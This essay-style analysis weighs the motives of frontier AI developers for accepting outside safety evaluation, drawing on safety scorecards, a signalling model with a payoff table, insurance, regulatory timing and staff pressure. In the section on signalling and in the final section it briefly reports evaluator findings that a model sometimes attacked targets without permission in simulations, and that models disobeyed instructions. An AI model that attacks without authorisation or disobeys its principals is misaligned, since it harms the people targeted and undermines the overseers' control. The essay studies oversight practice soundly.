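The differences between commitments are more useful for judging motives. Companies were most likely to do things that took little effort or helped them sell. All 16 published information about what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. All 16 also got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to NIST's consortium, which requires little of its members. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with government, through the agreements that let the US institute test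 their models. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights from theft, though some may have had good precautions they kept secret.

Promises made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 followed a similar pattern. Twenty companies said they would publish safety frameworks, set limits on severe risks, and not release a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. Eight had not published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

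*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so standards that no developer has met don't fully explain the low scores. Seven of the 12 scored zero for the role they gave internal auditors. Many companies said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development.

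These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. It may also have a legal reason to promise little, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A precise commitment to outside testing therefore creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids.

Scorecards let readers follow companies over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

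The companies that lead on risk assessment have hardly changed. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers. One of its reviewers complained of minimal investment in outside evaluation. A year later, the same three companies had the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+ each, and OpenAI ranked first in the category partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. Only half of the indicators in that category concern outside scrutiny, so the grade also reflects the companies' own tests.

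Five companies answered the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Five also answered in 2026. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and that Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models. Mistral has a point, since a grade based partly on disclosure will favour companies that publish a lot. Grades from different editions aren't perfectly comparable, because the 2026 edition added indicators on military use and safety incidents.

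The 2026 index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached dangerous limits. The same four companies let METR examine their internal models early that year. They were more willing to let outsiders look for dangers than to say in advance how they would respond to any that were found.

### When a test is a signal

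Customers learn little from a vague safety framework, because a careless company can write one as easily as a careful one. In economics, an action works as a signal if it benefits only the kind of company that customers are looking for. Outside testing signals care only if it burdens careless developers more than careful ones or can produce a damaging public result.

Suppose customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, and a developer they believe to be careful earns an extra $10 million. A test costs either developer $2 million. If each can choose an easy test, both pass and each gains $8 million.

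Now suppose an evaluator chooses a harder test, which finds something damaging 10% of the time at the careful developer and 70% of the time at the careless one. If developers can hide bad reports and take fresh tests until they get a clean report, the careful developer needs 1.1 tests on average and the careless one 3.3, which both can afford. But if the evaluator runs one test and publishes the result, a developer with a bad report loses the extra $10 million and another $15 million in existing business.

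| Rules of the test | Careful developer's average gain | Careless developer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses an easy test | $8 million | $8 million |
| Evaluator chooses; developer can hide failures and try again | $7.8 million | $3.3 million |
| Evaluator chooses and publishes every result | $5.5 million | −$9.5 million |

The careless developer stays out only when the evaluator publishes every result, so only then can customers learn something from a company's decision to take part. Under the other rules, both developers can show a clean report, and customers who realise this will stop paying extra for one.

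Compulsory repairs could also discourage the careless developer from taking part. Say a company had to fix what the evaluator found, and repairs cost the careful developer $1 million and the careless one $12 million. The careful developer would still gain $7 million from a clean report, while the careless one would lose $4 million. This would work without a public failure, but somebody would have to make sure the company did the repairs.

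Most real arrangements fall between these cases. Companies in METR's early 2026 exercise could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their confidential information, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. A customer therefore couldn't infer from a company's participation that it was more careful than the other three. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra came closer to a real signal, because AISI publicly reported that the model sometimes attacked targets without permission.

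### Do buyers, insurers and investors reward testing?

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that the market could reward good audits. Few businesses can evaluate a frontier model themselves, so a credible audit would save them work and help a careful developer win contracts. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that used audited models, and those businesses could cite the audit as evidence of reasonable care if something went wrong. Underwriters Laboratories is a precedent. Companies choose to pay it to test and certify their products because people avoid goods without its certification.

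The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI and later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. He thinks insurers could force developers to accept audits without a law, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. For example, a business-interruption insurer might refuse to cover a heavy user of AI unless an independent party had evaluated the model. Large customers could make an audit a condition of purchase.

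AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched, and its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to profit from this kind of demand. Two of the paper's authors work there. The paper's argument is plausible, but it is mostly about what buyers and insurers might do.

There is little direct evidence that private benefits already reward frontier developers for outside testing. *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), a February press release from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, describes one case. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for work such as customer support, put its agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures to earn a certificate. Insurers then offered a policy covering mistakes such as giving a customer wrong information.

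This shows that an insurer will sometimes make cover depend on a test. But the announcement doesn't give the policy's price or show that certification won any customers. ElevenLabs also isn't a frontier developer, and the test covered everyday business risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself suggests that insurance is better suited to the risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A bigger insurance market might therefore pay for many tests of customer-service agents but few tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

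According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, insurers were still deciding in autumn 2026 how far to cover AI risks, and Congress hadn't settled who would be liable for harm from frontier models. Until coverage and liability are clearer, an insurer can't easily say how much a good test report should reduce a developer's premium.

Companies that sell to similar customers can differ widely in their safety commitments. Anthropic and Cohere both sell mainly to businesses, so a desire for credibility should affect them in much the same way. But Anthropic had the best safety framework of the 12 and Cohere the worst, and they scored 80% and 43% on the White House commitments. Cohere's models are less capable, so its customers have less to worry about and outside evaluators have less to test. Even so, selling to businesses isn't enough to make a developer promise much.

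Credibility could still matter to developers even if its effect on sales is too small to detect. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion a year to businesses and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. If outside testing raised those sales by 0.07%, the developer would gain $2.8 million. No one, including the company, could separate such a small effect from the other reasons customers choose a model. The lack of good evidence is therefore a reason to doubt the market argument, but it doesn't refute it.

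Supporters of this argument acknowledge that private benefits may not persuade every developer. Some, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't focus on selling to businesses, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. That would directly create demand for audits, but only from developers that want government contracts.

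### Regulators and the problem of timing

The timing of many decisions is consistent with developers seeking goodwill from regulators. Eight developers opened their models to the public at DEF CON after the White House announced the event. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI a day after reports that mandatory reviews were being considered. The autumn 2026 pledges to admit outside assessors came amid calls for regulation.

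xAI is a particularly interesting case. It failed the 2026 scorecard and didn't answer the survey, which suggests little interest in public approval of its safety practices. But it did sign with CAISI, and its owner joined the White House accord. A company that mainly wanted officials' goodwill might behave in just this way, especially as CAISI has published little since. Still, Musk may also want the technical help, and one company can't settle the question.

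Timing alone can't prove why a developer takes part, because events that alarm regulators usually alarm other groups too. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made new laws more likely, but it also gave OpenAI's customers, employees and leaders reasons to want outside scrutiny. Any of these pressures could explain OpenAI's later pledge. Internal documents could show which ones mattered, and so could a period in which one pressure changed while the others stayed the same.

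In early 2025 the Trump administration withdrew President Biden's executive order on AI and was friendlier to the industry, so developers had less to fear from federal regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic still kept working with the US institute, and they tested each other's models that summer. Federal pressure therefore probably wasn't their only reason for taking part. But California and the European Union were still making rules, and a company might keep cooperating because it expects the politics to change again.

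Developers still face the threat of stricter law. In a Carnegie Endowment survey, about three-quarters of Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced models (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Given that support, voluntary testing could be a sensible way for developers to influence the terms of a requirement, even if it can't prevent one.

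### Expertise, leaders and staff

There is better evidence that developers learn something useful from outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the British and American institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, which developers then fixed. A developer can save a lot of money by discovering a fault before its customers do. The institutes don't charge for their work, so what a developer learns only has to outweigh the staff time, delay and risk of leaks.

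However, most of the companies that do the least testing themselves also take little part in outside testing. The three with the best grades for risk assessment, which have large teams of their own, are among the most active participants. If developers took part mainly to gain expertise, those with weak testing teams should be the keenest. The pattern may exist because a company needs skilled staff to use an evaluator's findings, or because evaluators most want to examine the most capable models. A desire for expertise also doesn't explain why a developer would agree to a public report when it could learn the same things in private.

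Conviction might explain Anthropic's record better than private benefits do. The company ranked first in the study of safety frameworks and on the 2026 scorecard, and second on the White House commitments. Its rivals serve many of the same customers and face many of the same laws, so ranking in the top two under three different methods suggests a cause particular to the company. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment for evaluators, which would reduce its control over them.

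But a company whose brand depends on being careful would act much like one whose leaders really are careful. The two should differ when safety requires sacrifices, and Anthropic's record in those cases is less impressive. It weakened its promise to pause and released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Its leaders may sincerely believe in outside testing but be unwilling to fall behind competitors for the sake of it.

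Employees can add to the pressure on developers because they are hard to replace. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring. CNBC reported that researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology before Amodei published an essay promising to admit evaluators. Some employees of leading AI companies have donated to AVERI, and Brundage suggested that these donors know about problems their companies keep hidden.

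Staff pressure works only if employees feel safe speaking up. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If he is right, OpenAI employees may now have less influence over outside testing than they did before the company promised more outside testing.

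### Rules that burden rivals

Large developers may also take part to shape the rules that smaller rivals will have to follow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning SAFA without Cohere, whose chief executive called the dominant developers a cartel. In a September paper, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned of "regulatory moats" and of industry capturing the system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The group also noted that companies' proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks, which could leave harms to civil rights with little scrutiny.

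This motive would explain why developers spend so much effort on standards, including guidance that anyone can use for free. It fits less well with OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act, whose compulsory audits would apply to the largest developers, including OpenAI. A company that only wanted to burden smaller rivals would prefer a rule that also covered those rivals.

OpenAI could still benefit if the Act forced large competitors that do little testing to spend as much as OpenAI does. That motive would be commercial, but not necessarily bad for the public. In the five-developer example, each company would be better off under a rule that made all five pay, so a company that was willing to contribute but tired of free-riders would also support such a rule.

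### Is it mostly public relations?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on evaluators, worries that companies may test their models to reassure the public without really looking for problems. She also told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit to being careful about what they say so that companies will invite them back. Such evaluators can help a company look open while leaving out what would embarrass it most.

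Much of the record is consistent with her view. Companies have made broad promises and kept the easier ones. The joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only models that were already public. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Outsiders still run less than a third of the evaluations in developers' system cards, according to the 2026 study of 519 evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some system cards don't name the outside evaluators, which makes their work hard to check.

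The strongest evidence against a purely public relations motive is that developers have accepted unfavourable findings and returned for further testing. A finding that a model disobeys instructions counts as unfavourable because it doesn't appeal to customers, whereas a report of exceptional hacking ability, though alarming, also advertises the model.

OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra after AISI had reported GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic published criticisms of each other's models in 2025, then reportedly discussed a formal agreement for more tests. Both companies also gave METR further access after it published a pessimistic report on four companies. A company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to stop taking part after results like these.

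OpenAI may have continued partly because refusing AISI would have looked worse than another bad report. The published findings may also be unrepresentative, because outsiders can't count the ones that contracts kept secret. If developers blocked nine damaging reports for each one they allowed, the published examples would look much less impressive. These examples show that developers sometimes accept embarrassment, but developers may still limit how much of it they face.

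Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that companies that test only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and that evaluators then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Also, once every large developer has to hire an auditor, as Illinois will require from 2028, hiring one will no longer suggest that a company is unusually careful. Customers would have to look instead at what the auditor found and whether the company gave it more access than the law required.
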